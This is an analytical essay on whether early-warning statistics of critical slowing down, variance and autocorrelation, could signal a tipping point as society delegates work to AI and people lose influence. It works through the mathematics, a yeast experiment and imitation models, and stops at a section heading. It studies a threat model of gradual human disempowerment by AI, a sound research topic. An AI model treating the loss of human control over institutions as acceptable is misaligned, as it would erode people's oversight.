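# Whether Critical-Slowing-Down Warnings Can Apply to Society's Delegation to AI

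## The proposal to watch for warning signs of over-delegation

Some systems recover from small shocks more and more slowly as they approach an abrupt change. Researchers call this critical slowing down. They have looked for it in lakes, forests, ocean currents and patients with depression, because a system that recovers slowly may be close to a large shift even while its average condition looks normal. In 2026 a few authors suggested that the same sign might appear in a society that delegates more and more of its work to AI.

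Delegation here means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. A clerk delegates when she has a language model draft a letter, and so does a ministry that has software rank benefit applications. Most individual acts of delegation are sensible, because the machine is cheaper or better and the person can take the task back, but the worry is about their combined effect.

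In *Position*, a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed that worry into the concept of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. They argue that because firms have so far needed workers, and governments have needed taxpayers and officials, ordinary people have had some influence over institutions that might otherwise have ignored them. Once AI does the work, that influence weakens. This can happen without any AI rebelling, so they think that making each system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

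They also claim that the losses reinforce one another. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has little reason to keep them represented. AI may also give that state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. This makes it harder for people to organise and resist losing their representation, and the cycle repeats. Kulveit and colleagues expect the outcome to be global and permanent, and think it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

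This picture is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario as one of its two targets and identifies an assumption shared by all such scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. It is also unclear whether the loss, if it comes, would be steady or include a point of no return. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and his co-authors include finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weak among their research priorities. If such a point exists, advance warning of it would be valuable, and critical slowing down is one possible way to get it.

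### A ball in a valley

A system that can tip can be pictured as a ball in a valley so muddy that the ball rolls slowly and never overshoots the bottom. The bottom is a stable state, meaning a condition to which the system returns after a small disturbance, such as a kick up the slope. Over the years, a forcing, meaning whatever reshapes the land, makes the valley shallower, while a second valley lies beyond the ridge. For a long time the ball's resting place hardly moves, but the ball takes longer to return after each kick because the gentler slope pushes it back more weakly. Tipping occurs when the first valley flattens and the ball rolls into the second. Restoring the land a little will not bring the ball back, because there is now a ridge in the way.

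An insurer's claims office can replace the ball as an example (the numbers here are invented). Twenty assessors settle claims with the help of an AI system, and the quantity to track is the share of claims they could settle properly without it. The office has a stable state as long as skill renews itself: assessors who know the work get the hard cases, which keep them in practice, and they train the newcomers. The departure of three experienced people in one month is a disturbance, from which the office needs perhaps four months to recover. The forcing is the quality and price of the AI. As the system improves, managers send fewer claims to people, who get less practice. The office then needs eight months to recover from the next three departures, and two years to recover from the three after that. Eventually too few people can teach the work. The office settles into its other stable state,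 in which managers send everything to the AI because the staff are slow, and the staff stay slow because they get no claims.

Managers would see very little of this in the firm's ordinary figures, because claims go out on time in both states. They can find out whether the staff could still work without the system only by having them try. If the staff first try on the day the system fails for good, managers will learn the answer too late for it to be useful.

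Analysts compute an early-warning statistic from a series of measurements and read a rise in it as a sign of critical slowing down. The two usual choices are variance, which measures how widely the quantity swings, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. Both tend to rise because a ball that returns slowly is still off-centre when the next kick arrives.

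The method is attractive because it requires little knowledge of the system. When any stable state is about to vanish, the bottom of its valley flattens, so an analyst studying the claims office needs neither its equations nor the position of the ridge between the two valleys. This would be useful for studying delegation to AI, since nobody has a trustworthy model of how a whole society comes to depend on it. However, a rising statistic doesn't show when the shift will happen or what the second valley is like.

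### Who has proposed it for AI

The most direct proposal comes from three electrical engineers in South Korea, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They built a model in which human skill and delegation affect each other, and simulated it at different levels of AI capability, measured relative to human experts. Average human skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.80 when capability was below 0.80, but fell to about 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and about 0.16 at 0.90. In their discussion, they cite work by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that critical slowing down and rising variance often precede abrupt transitions. They suggest that watching for both in measures of AI-dependent skill could give advance warning of the collapse.

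Park and colleagues make the suggestion in two sentences and do not specify which skill measure to watch. The main text does not calculate either statistic, although their simulations, with 50 repeats at each of 50 levels of AI capability, would have been the obvious place to try. They think current evidence supports the rates at which unused skills decay but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

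In the paper's equations without random fluctuations, the skilled state stays stable until AI capability reaches 1. In the simulations, it collapses near 0.85 because chance pushes people out of it while it is still stable. A statistic that responds to declining stability may therefore change little before the collapse, which makes the proposal harder to use than it looks.

The other difficulty is timing. To connect the model to real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's benchmark scores by those of human experts and average the results. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 0.86, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scores 0.96. By these figures, AI had passed the threshold three years before anyone proposed watching for its approach. Park and colleagues treat the figures as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate competence in real work, so the threshold may still lie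 ahead. Anyone applying the proposal would first have to determine whether society has already passed it.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, went further and calculated the slowing itself. Their model tracks two human abilities that support each other: fluid reasoning (the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). In one version, AI weakens the path from reasoning to knowledge, as might happen if people stopped working things out for themselves. As machine capacity grows, both abilities settle at lower levels, and the stable state disappears when capacity reaches 11.98 in the model's units. Close to that point, the recovery rate falls roughly with the square root of the remaining distance (the fitted exponent is 0.462).

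With that exponent, an observer would see recovery slow modestly for most of the approach to the tipping point and dramatically only near the end. Halving the distance to the tipping point makes recovery take only about 1.4 times as long. For recovery to take eight times as long, the distance has to shrink to roughly a hundredth of what it was, assuming the relation holds over so wide a range.

Jolakoski and colleagues do not present this as a warning system that is ready to use. They know of no multi-year record of human cognition under sustained AI use, so they set the strength of AI's effects by hand and varied it instead of estimating it from data. The model also leaves out random fluctuations and differences between people, and both would have to be added before the slowing could serve as an "operational monitoring target". Applying the model to society's delegation to AI raises a further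 problem, because it describes abilities in a mind. A claims office can lose its ability to work without AI while every employee stays as sharp as before, because it does not replace the ones who leave.

Other authors want early warning of some kind but don't propose a statistic to monitor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests in one sentence that methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might detect gradual disempowerment before its worst effects, once the concept is clearer. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) introduces a "reversibility threshold", past which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild lost human capacity. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions delegate and how the losses are spread among them. The paper leaves its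 location for any real institution as a research question.

Forum discussion of early signs has mostly turned to surveys. One writer surveyed 299 employees of UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools, and wondered whether the answers were a small-scale sign of disempowerment. Daily users reported the most deference to AI output and the most difficulty working without it. This is useful, but the survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot be used to measure recovery from disturbances.

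Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, come closest to saying what a government should do with a warning, though they propose no slowing-down statistic either. They argue that where harm spreads quickly through connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies while the burdens of early action often only add up, so regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information. If that holds for delegation, a warning method that gives a fair number of false alarms could still be worth heeding. Waiting for a clear signal might then be the worst policy, particularly if most of the slowing comes as late as the arithmetic above implies.

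### What would have to be true

None of these papers applies an early-warning statistic to real data on delegation. Whether doing so would be useful depends on six conditions. Depending on which condition fails, the statistic either misses a real tipping point or warns of one that isn't approaching.

1. There must be two stable states under the same outside conditions. If skill in the claims office simply declines in step with the price of AI, there is no ridge to cross and nothing to be warned of. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) offers some theoretical support: in its model of repeated AI-assisted learning, two lasting outcomes can appear when people adjust their reliance on AI as they go, but a fixed level of delegation leads to only one. That makes two states possible. It does not establish them for any actual office or country.

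2. The forcing must change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. An office that needs four months to get over a disturbance never settles if a much better AI system arrives every three. According to the review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), conventional warnings often miss tipping that depends on the speed of change. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied a related trap, in which a slow system tips and drags a faster one with it. Warnings for the faster system may then come only while the slow one is already tipping. If losses in the economy really do spread to the state, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear, this case deserves attention.

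3. Shocks must be small, and they must keep coming. Without them the ball sits still and shows nothing about the slope. One very large shock can throw it over the ridge while the valley is still deep.

4. The people involved must respond to present conditions. A ball has no expectations, but insurers do. If each of them expects its rivals to automate next year, they may all dismiss their assessors now, from a position that was recovering perfectly well on last month's figures.

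5. Some quantity must carry the signal, and somebody must be recording it. The number of claims paid on time would not do. The share that staff could settle unaided might, but an office has little commercial reason to test it.

6. The record must be long, and its other properties must stay constant. New software, a merger or a changed definition of a settled claim can all alter the variance without any loss of stability. Length is a problem even for widely measured skills. The average mathematics score in PISA, the OECD's international school test, is the longest series to which Park and colleagues fitted their model, and between 2003 and 2022 it has seven points.

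## How a nearing tipping point raises variance and autocorrelation

What an analyst should look for in such a record, whatever its length, follows from a single equation:

dx/dt = m − x²

The variable x is the condition of the system, for instance how well the claims office could work without its AI, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The number m is the distance to the tipping point, and it shrinks to zero as the forcing grows. A fold is a kind of tipping point at which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. Mathematicians use this equation despite its simplicity because nearly every model with a fold reduces to it close to the fold, in suitable units.

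### Recovery close to a fold

x stops changing when x² equals m, so the system has two resting points, √m and −√m. If x is a little above √m, x² exceeds m and x falls back. If x is a little below √m, it rises again. So √m is the stable state, the bottom of the valley. The other point, −√m, is the ridge. A system just above it moves back towards the valley, and one just below it slides away. As m shrinks, the valley bottom and the ridge approach each other. They meet when m is zero, and once m is negative, x falls without limit. A real system would settle in its second stable state, which lies outside the neighbourhood that the equation covers.

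To find the speed of recovery, suppose a shock has moved the system a small distance y away from the stable state, so that x = √m + y. Putting this into the equation gives

dy/dt = m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y²

When y is small, y² is much smaller still (0.01 squared is 0.0001), so the last term hardly matters. What remains is dy/dt = −k·y, with

k = 2√m

This k is the recovery rate. The displacement shrinks in proportion to its own size, so after time t a fraction e^(−kt) of it remains. After one recovery time, 1/k, about 37 per cent remains. As m goes to zero, so does k, and a disturbance that once faded in weeks may last for years.

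Most of the slowing comes late because of the square root in this formula (an exponent of one half, close to the one that Jolakoski and colleagues fitted). The ridge also lies exactly 2√m from the stable state, so the recovery rate and the safety margin shrink together in this model. A slow recovery can therefore indicate a narrow margin.

### Adding random shocks

Nobody can observe k directly in a system that is simply going about its business, but its effect shows in the system's fluctuations. Suppose that small random pushes arrive all the time, up as often as down and each independent of the last, and let s stand for their strength. Two things now happen to the variance V, the average squared distance from the stable state. The pushes add to it at a rate of s² per unit of time. Recovery takes away from it at a rate of 2kV, because a displacement that shrinks at rate k has a square that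 shrinks twice as fast. The variance settles where gain and loss are equal:

V = s²/(2k)

The autocorrelation is even easier to find. Take two readings separated by an interval Δt. By the second, a fraction e^(−kΔt) of the first displacement is left, and everything else comes from new pushes that have nothing to do with the old ones. The correlation between one reading and the next, the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

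a = e^(−kΔt)

The table works these formulas out for a few illustrative values of m, with one unit of time between readings.

| Distance to the fold (m) | Recovery rate (k) | Recovery time (1/k) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 s² |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 1.25 s² |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 2.5 s² |

Between the first row and the last, the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82 and the variance grows tenfold. Most of this happens late, and the variance only doubles over the first three quarters of the way to the fold.

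(The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* takes the same steps for an equation with two valleys, but its formula for the variance lacks two squares. For readings at regular intervals the correct version is σ²/(1 − a²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks that accumulate between one reading and the next.)

The formulas also apply to the invented claims office, if its successive recovery times of four months, eight months and two years are values of 1/k. When somebody tests unaided skill every month, the autocorrelation rises from 0.78 to 0.88 to 0.96, and the variance ends up six times as large as it began. With one test a year, the autocorrelation for the same office rises from 0.05 to 0.22 to 0.61. An autocorrelation therefore means little without the interval between readings, and even then the useful information is in how it changes.

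### Why one statistic is not enough

The strength of the shocks, s, appears in the formula for the variance but not in the one for the autocorrelation. If the shocks double in strength while the valley keeps its shape, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation does not change. A flatter valley raises both. This difference is the reason to read them together. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024), a review of two decades of such work, also notes that outside forcing can change the variance by itself.

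If the variance in the claims office rose sixfold while the monthly autocorrelation stayed at 0.78, the shocks would have become about 2.4 times as strong, perhaps because a new competitor across the street was hiring assessors several at a time. Management would have a staffing problem, but the office would still recover from each loss as quickly as before. Conversely, if better pay makes departures rarer and smaller while the valley flattens, the variance can stay level all the way to the fold, and only the rise in autocorrelation will warn of it.

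Besides being small, the shocks have to be independent of one another, and in a real office they may not be. If resignations start to come in runs because people leave with their friends, variance and autocorrelation can both rise even though the office is as stable as ever. A rise in both is better evidence of a nearing tipping point than a rise in either alone, but it can't rule out this explanation.

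A more direct method is to wait for a disturbance and time the recovery. Dakos and colleagues note that this requires a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of the level to which the system should return. Ordinary records rarely provide either, so most researchers use variance and autocorrelation instead.

### Where the idea came from

Ecologists have known since the 1960s that a system can change suddenly when its surroundings change only a little. According to *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), they could predict such a shift only with the right model of the system, which they could get only after having had the chance to observe the shift. A warning sign that needed no model would avoid this problem.

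Physicists already had the term critical slowing down. *A universal law of the characteristic return time near thresholds* (Wissel, 1984) brought into ecology the general result that, in models built from continuous differential equations, the time a system takes to recover from a disturbance grows without limit as a threshold nears. In 2004 the climate researchers Hermann Held and Thomas Kleinen turned this result into a measure that can be computed from a time series, and used it to track rising autocorrelation in a simulated Atlantic circulation as it approached collapse. Marten Scheffer and co-authors reviewed the theory and early evidence in *Nature* in 2009, and suggested that the same symptoms might occur in a wide class of systems, from fisheries to ancient climates. Most later work, including the proposal to monitor AI-dependent skills, builds on that suggestion.

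### A fold in a test tube

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) provides the clearest evidence that variance and autocorrelation rise near a tipping point in living populations as well as in models. It reports an experiment on brewer's yeast. Earlier laboratory studies had found warning signs in water fleas and cyanobacteria, but neither had established by experiment where the tipping point was, and the water fleas probably did not go through a fold at all.

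Yeast suits the purpose because it feeds on sucrose cooperatively. The cells break the sucrose down outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar its neighbours have broken down. At medium densities, the growth rate per cell is about 40 per cent higher than at low densities. A sparse population may therefore die out in conditions where a dense one thrives, which gives the system its two stable states.

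Every day the experimenters moved a small part of each culture into fresh sugar solution and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750. The dilution factor acted as a death rate and was the forcing. Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors, which let them map the valley (the stable density) and the ridge (the critical density) directly. At a factor of 250, all populations settled at a healthy density. From 500 to 1,600, populations that started above the critical density survived and those that started below it died out. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density climbed until the two met in a fold. At still higher factors, every population collapsed.

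They then tested the safety margin by exposing the cultures to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations under light dilution recovered, but those under heavier dilution went extinct, even though they had been steady before the shock.

To measure the fluctuations, the experimenters let at least 46 replicate populations settle at each dilution factor and tracked them for five days. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) began to rise at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well before the fold, and more than doubled. Relative to the average density, it grew more than fourfold, partly because the average was falling. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long a fluctuation stays correlated with its own past, rose from less than two days to more than a week at factors above 1,200. The experimenters also timed the return to the stable density directly and found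 that it slowed.

These figures fit the formulas fairly well. If the autocorrelation time equals 1/k, as it should in theory, then 1/k grew at least 3.5-fold, and with shocks of constant strength the standard deviation should grow by a factor of at least 1.9. This check is rough because daily transfers are not quite the continuous process assumed in the derivation. Theory had also suggested a third warning sign, that fluctuations would become lopsided near a fold, but Dai and colleagues found no systematic change in lopsidedness.

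So the effect is real, but the experiment was far from a forecast. Each population lived under one fixed dilution factor, so the experiment compared different populations rather than following one as its conditions worsened. Later work with the same yeast did let conditions deteriorate slowly, and relative variation and autocorrelation again rose before the collapse. The experimenters also knew where the fold was, and they had at least 46 replicates of each condition, which is how five days of readings could be enough. Boettiger and colleagues count this among the best demonstrations of the effect and add that the signal is reliable at least when there is sufficient sampling, with replicates and controls, but a country that delegates its office work to AI has no replicates.

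### Smooth changes that look the same

In the yeast, everyone knew that a collapse lay ahead. Outside the laboratory an analyst would have to infer it from the statistics, and here the method is weaker than its early reputation. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, took a classic model of overgrazed pasture and asked whether variance and autocorrelation behave differently when no collapse is coming. In the units of their study, the vegetation V changes as

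dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

The first term is growth, which stops when the vegetation reaches K, the most that the land can carry. The second is what the animals eat, and c, the grazing rate, is the forcing. K alone determines what kind of change occurs. With K at 10 there is a fold. The equation implies that the vegetation collapses when c passes about 2.60 and recovers only after c falls below about 1.79. With K at 5.2 the decline is steep but continuous. With K at 2 it is gentle throughout, and removing animals brings the vegetation back along the same path.

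Kéfi and colleagues simulated each case with random shocks, taking 200 readings at every grazing rate. Both statistics rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gentle case, where the recovery rate never reached zero. When the equation is solved for K = 2, the recovery rate drops from 1 without grazing to about 0.5 at a grazing rate of 1, then climbs again as grazing increases. As it drops, the variance doubles and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61, with one unit of time between readings. An analyst with only those figures could easily mistake them for the approach of a fold, because in the fold equation they would correspond to m falling from 0.25 to about 0.06.

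They also found slowing before other kinds of bifurcation, including one where a population dwindles to nothing without any jump and one where a steady population begins to cycle. On their reading, the system becomes more sensitive to disturbance in all these cases, whether or not a catastrophic change follows.

For delegation to AI, this removes part of the method's appeal, which was that it needs little knowledge of the system. Suppose unaided skill in the claims office declines smoothly as AI gets cheaper, and would return just as smoothly if AI became expensive again. Both statistics might still rise, and the ministry that acted on them would be trying to prevent a collapse that was not coming. Evidence for two stable states therefore has to come from somewhere other than the warning statistics. Kéfi and colleagues point to past abrupt changes in the same system, a tendency of similar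 systems to cluster around different states, and mechanisms that could hold a system in either of two states. All of these require detailed knowledge of the system's history or workings.

Kéfi and colleagues seriously consider acting on the warning anyway, as a precaution, but note that a false alarm can also do harm. They also cite an economic analysis of shared ecosystems with a collapse threshold, in which the most profitable level of use tended to lie very close to the threshold. If the same holds for delegation, which no study has settled, a well-run firm might hand over work to AI almost up to the point where it could no longer take it back, and its variance and autocorrelation would then routinely be high.

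### Abrupt shifts without slowing down

A system can also change abruptly without a rise in variance beforehand. Boettiger and colleagues describe Hastings and Wysham's 2010 model of a food chain, in which three species migrate between six patches of habitat. All three species persist, and their populations fluctuate chaotically, meaning irregularly and without repeating, but within limits. When the environment becomes slightly more variable, the top predator dies out and the rest of the system quickly enters a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the lopsidedness of any population changes before this happens.

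This is because the valley picture assumes a system that would come to rest if left alone, and the method measures how strongly the system is pulled back to its resting place. A chaotic system has no resting place and can cross a boundary from one kind of behaviour to another without the restoring force weakening, so there is no slowing to detect.

Boettiger and colleagues found examples in which the usual rule would mislead. In one model of a prey population with chaotic swings, variance falls as predation rises towards the level that wipes the prey out. In another example, without chaos, variance also falls before a sudden shift. Someone who had learned the rule from the yeast would mistake this fall for a sign of safety. They conclude that an analyst has to work out what kind of system it is before choosing a statistic, since the same change could signal danger in one system and safety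 in another.

It is hard to say how much this matters for delegation. Park and colleagues and Jolakoski and colleagues both built models in which skill settles to a steady level when AI capability stays constant. For such models, the yeast is a better guide than the food chain. But they chose those equations, and no record of real delegation is long enough to show whether anything settles. If variance and autocorrelation at the claims office stayed flat, that would reassure only someone who already had reason to think that the office has a steady state and would leave it through a fold.

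### Why a rising signal gives no date

In the fold equation, if m shrinks steadily, the date of the tipping point can be calculated from the recovery rate k. Since k = 2√m, k² equals 4m and falls in a straight line. If an analyst measured k = 2 at the start and k = 1 after seven and a half years, k² would have fallen from 4 to 1, and extending the line to zero would correctly place the equation's tipping point in year ten.

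The pasture shows how this extrapolation can go wrong. With K at 2, an analyst who measured the recovery rate without grazing and again at a grazing rate of 1 would get k² values of 1 and 0.25. A straight line through them reaches zero at a grazing rate of about 1.33. The pasture's actual recovery rate there is about 0.55, slightly higher than the 0.5 at a grazing rate of 1, and it does not collapse at that or any higher grazing rate. Even where a fold exists, the predicted date holds only if the forcing changes at a steady pace, and there is no particular reason to expect the price and quality of AI to do so. Kéfi and colleagues say more generally that the indicators change gradually, make sense only against a baseline, and do not measure the distance to the transition.

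Low variance and autocorrelation are also ambiguous, because a system can show them after it has tipped. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* presents a simulation in which autocorrelation rises as the fold approaches, then falls once the system has jumped. The fall is expected, since the system now sits in the second valley, which may be steep. In the review's two-valley equation, dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ, the upper stable state has a recovery rate of 2 when the forcing φ is zero. That state vanishes when φ falls to about −0.385, and the system lands in a lower state with a recovery rate of 3, so it recovers faster than it did at the start. A claims office that had already lost its ability to work unaided would show small, quickly fading fluctuations around a very low level of skill. It would look healthy unless someone also measured the skill itself. This matters because, on the benchmark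 figures that Park and colleagues use, AI may have passed their threshold before anyone began to watch.

A more modest reading survives these objections. *Resilience indicators* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2015) treats slow recovery as a sign of low resilience, meaning that a system is easy to tip, and suggests that it might be used to rank reefs or lakes as well as to warn of a shift in one of them. Kéfi and colleagues also think that slowing can indicate a loss of stability where there is no reason to expect a jump. That would be useful to know about the claims office, because an office that takes longer and longer to recover from resignations has become fragile whether or not it has a second stable state to tip into.

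## When delegation to AI has two stable states

The claims office can have a second stable state only if delegation by some insurers makes it more attractive to others. Suppose a few more insurers hand their claims to AI. If this makes delegation less attractive to the rest, for example because the software firms run short of capacity and raise their prices, the change fades and there is only one stable state. If it makes delegation more attractive, others follow, but a second stable state appears only when this feedback is strong enough that, over some range, a small rise in delegation leads to a larger one.

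### Feedbacks that could lock delegation in

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more attractive as more people use them. He traced these increasing returns to high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of coordinating with others, and the expectation that a popular technology will prevail. All four could apply to insurers' delegation to AI. Once most insurers delegate, garages may send their estimates in a format meant for software, and the college that trained assessors may close its course. An insurer that went back to human assessors would then face higher costs than it did before anyone delegated, even if the AI had not improved.

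Imitation can have the same effect without any change in costs. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of a hundred people, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, the first rioter brings in the second, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the riot stops at one person. This altered crowd can rest at either one rioter or a hundred. Managers who adopt AI once enough competitors have done so could behave the same way. Zeppini, Frenken and Kupers reviewed threshold models of technological transitions in 2014. The survey *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists multiple steady states among the standard results for such models.

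Within a firm, delegation could reinforce itself through skill loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to AI agents the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. The paper cites studies that found lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who relied on AI. These studies support the claim that delegation weakens skill, but a second stable state also requires weaker skill to lead to more delegation. Park and colleagues offer thinner evidence for that. They cite a study in which less experienced programmers accepted more of a coding assistant's suggestions, and another in which 42 per cent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. Neither study followed people whose skill was declining to see whether they delegated more.

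### How strong the feedback has to be

A model from economics shows where the line falls for imitation. In the simplest version of the model by Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, each person chooses one of two options, here to delegate or not. The choice depends on the private advantage of delegating, h, on a wish to do as others do, whose strength is J, and on a random personal element. A further number, b, measures how closely people follow the first two considerations rather than the personal one. The average choice m (no relation to the distance to the fold in the earlier equation) runs from −1, where nobody delegates, to 1, where everybody does, so the share that delegates is (1 + m)/2. At a resting point,

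m = tanh(b(h + Jm))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1. The right-hand side is the average choice people make when they expect the average to be m. At a resting point, that expectation is correct.

When AI has no private advantage or disadvantage, h is zero and an even split is a resting point. If the average choice then drifts up to 0.01, people respond with an average of about bJ × 0.01. If bJ is below 1, this response is smaller than the drift, and the split returns to even. If bJ is above 1, the response is larger, and delegation grows until nearly everyone delegates. A drift the other way continues until almost nobody does. Two stable states therefore require bJ above 1, and any private advantage or disadvantage must also be fairly small.

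The table gives the solutions for one case on each side of the line, using illustrative values. The last two columns differ only in whether few or many people delegated at the start.

| Advantage of AI (bh) | Share delegating, bJ = 0.8 | bJ = 1.5, few at the outset | bJ = 1.5, many at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| −0.2 | 21% | 4% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 10% | 95% |
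| 0.2 | 79% | 18% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 97% | 97% |

With the stronger imitation, a society that starts with little delegation hardly responds as AI improves, and then it jumps. Rewriting the equation as bh = artanh(m) − 1.5m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh, shows where the jump occurs. In the low state, the right-hand side peaks where 1/(1 − m²) = 1.5, which gives m = −0.577 and bh = 0.208, with 21 per cent of people delegating. If AI improves any further, the low state disappears and the share jumps to 96 per cent. Making AI a little worse again does not reverse this, because the high state lasts until bh falls below −0.208. With the weaker imitation, raising bh from 0 to 0.208 increases the share smoothly from 50 to 80 per cent, and lowering bh to 0 again brings the share back along the same path.

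Recovery slows whether delegation jumps or changes smoothly. If people revise their choices at a steady pace, the recovery rate is proportional to 1 − bJ(1 − m²). With bJ at 1.5, it falls from 0.61 when bh is 0 to 0.13 when bh is 0.2, and reaches zero at the jump. With bJ at 0.8, it falls from 0.58 when bh is −0.3 to 0.2 at the even split, then rises again. A society on the smooth path would therefore take nearly three times as long to recover halfway through the change as at the start, much like the pasture that never collapsed. An analyst would need an estimate of bJ to know which path the society was on, and none of the models of AI dependence below includes one based on data.

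Brock and Durlauf also think the model is well suited to explaining large differences in behaviour between groups. In the table, two countries with the same AI at the same price could settle at 7 and 93 per cent if they started from different levels of delegation.

### Why a steep adoption curve is not evidence

On a chart, the jump from 21 to 96 per cent would look like a sudden steep climb in the use of AI. Many products climb steeply, though, without having a second stable state. In the model that Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe the spread of consumer durables, the share F of eventual buyers who have adopted grows as

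dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where p is the rate at which people adopt on their own and q is the strength of imitation. With illustrative values of 0.01 and 1 per year, the first tenth of buyers takes about two and a half years and the next eight tenths take a little over four. A larger q makes the climb as steep as one likes.

However steep the adoption curve is, its only stable state is F = 1, because dF/dt is positive at every lower value. If a scandal drove half the users away, the model predicts that they would return. Imitation changes how fast people adopt AI but not how many eventually do, because adopters in this model never reconsider. A steep rise in AI use therefore fits the Bass model as well as it fits a tipping point. An analyst would learn more from what happens when conditions worsen. If the price of AI rose back to its level of two years earlier, and use remained far higher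 than it was then, long after people had had time to adjust, that would be some evidence for a second stable state.

### Park, Kim and Han's model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues combine imitation with skill loss. Their model has two variables that run from 0 to 1, human skill H and the share of tasks that people delegate D. For a population in which everyone delegates equally, the equations are

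dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)(γ(K − H) + δD)

The first term in the skill equation is learning. People learn only by practicing on the tasks they keep (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant ε = 0.01 lets people relearn from zero skill. The second term is forgetting, at a rate β. In the delegation equation, K is the AI's capability relative to human experts. People delegate more when K exceeds their own skill, and δ is the pressure to do as others do.

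The model has two states that can be stable. In the skilled state, H is 1 and D is 0, and this state is stable as long as K is below 1. In the dependent state, H is 0 and D is 1, and it is stable at every K. Between them lies an unstable point, part of the ridge. As K rises towards 1, the unstable point moves towards the skilled state and reaches it when K is 1. Mathematicians call this a transcritical bifurcation. Unlike in a fold, the skilled state continues to exist, but it loses its stability, and from then on the smallest amount of delegation leads to complete dependence. (Near that point it is delegation, and not skill, that becomes slow to return to normal.)

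Skill loss and imitation can each produce two stable states without the other. When there is no imitation (δ = 0), the two states remain because of skill loss. Imitation produces them even if skill is held fixed, provided it is fixed a little above the AI's capability.

Both states are hard to take literally. The skilled state allows no delegation, so the model cannot represent an office that permanently sends a third of its claims to AI and still has good assessors. The dependent state is stable even when K is 0, so people with no skill would keep delegating everything to an AI that could do nothing.

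The collapse near a capability of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random shocks and occasional AI outages. Park and colleagues say the shocks cause the collapse to occur below a capability of 1, but their settings suggest that the starting point does. The baseline values in their supplement are 0.05 for α, 0.03 for β and 0.5 for both γ and δ. When K is 0.85, these values put the unstable point at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation of 9 per cent. The simulated people start with an average skill of 0.80 and delegate 10 per cent of their tasks. Because they are less skilled and delegate more than at the unstable point, they become dependent under the equations even without shocks. Solving the equations numerically from the same start gives a collapse at any capability above about 0.75.

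The two thresholds may differ because the simulations include outages, differences between people and a limit on the range of tasks AI can do, which the printed equations leave out. Still, if people start on the far side of the boundary between the two stable states, their collapse would not be the loss of a stable state, because they were never in one. There would be no approach to a tipping point for a warning statistic to detect.

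Park and colleagues also write that a society which had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equation does not support this. With no delegation and the baseline values, skill climbs from zero to one half in about 92 time steps. Under full delegation, it halves in about 23. Relearning therefore takes around four times as long as forgetting, far less than the ratio of centuries to a decade. (The supplement gives about 2,000 steps for the same climb, while a check in the main text gives 78 for recovery.) In this model, the dependent state lasts mainly because people continue to delegate.

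That also explains why forced practice helps. At a capability of 0.9, simulated skill rises from 0.16 to 0.31 when people must do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and to 0.53 when they must do two fifths.

### What the data behind the model can support

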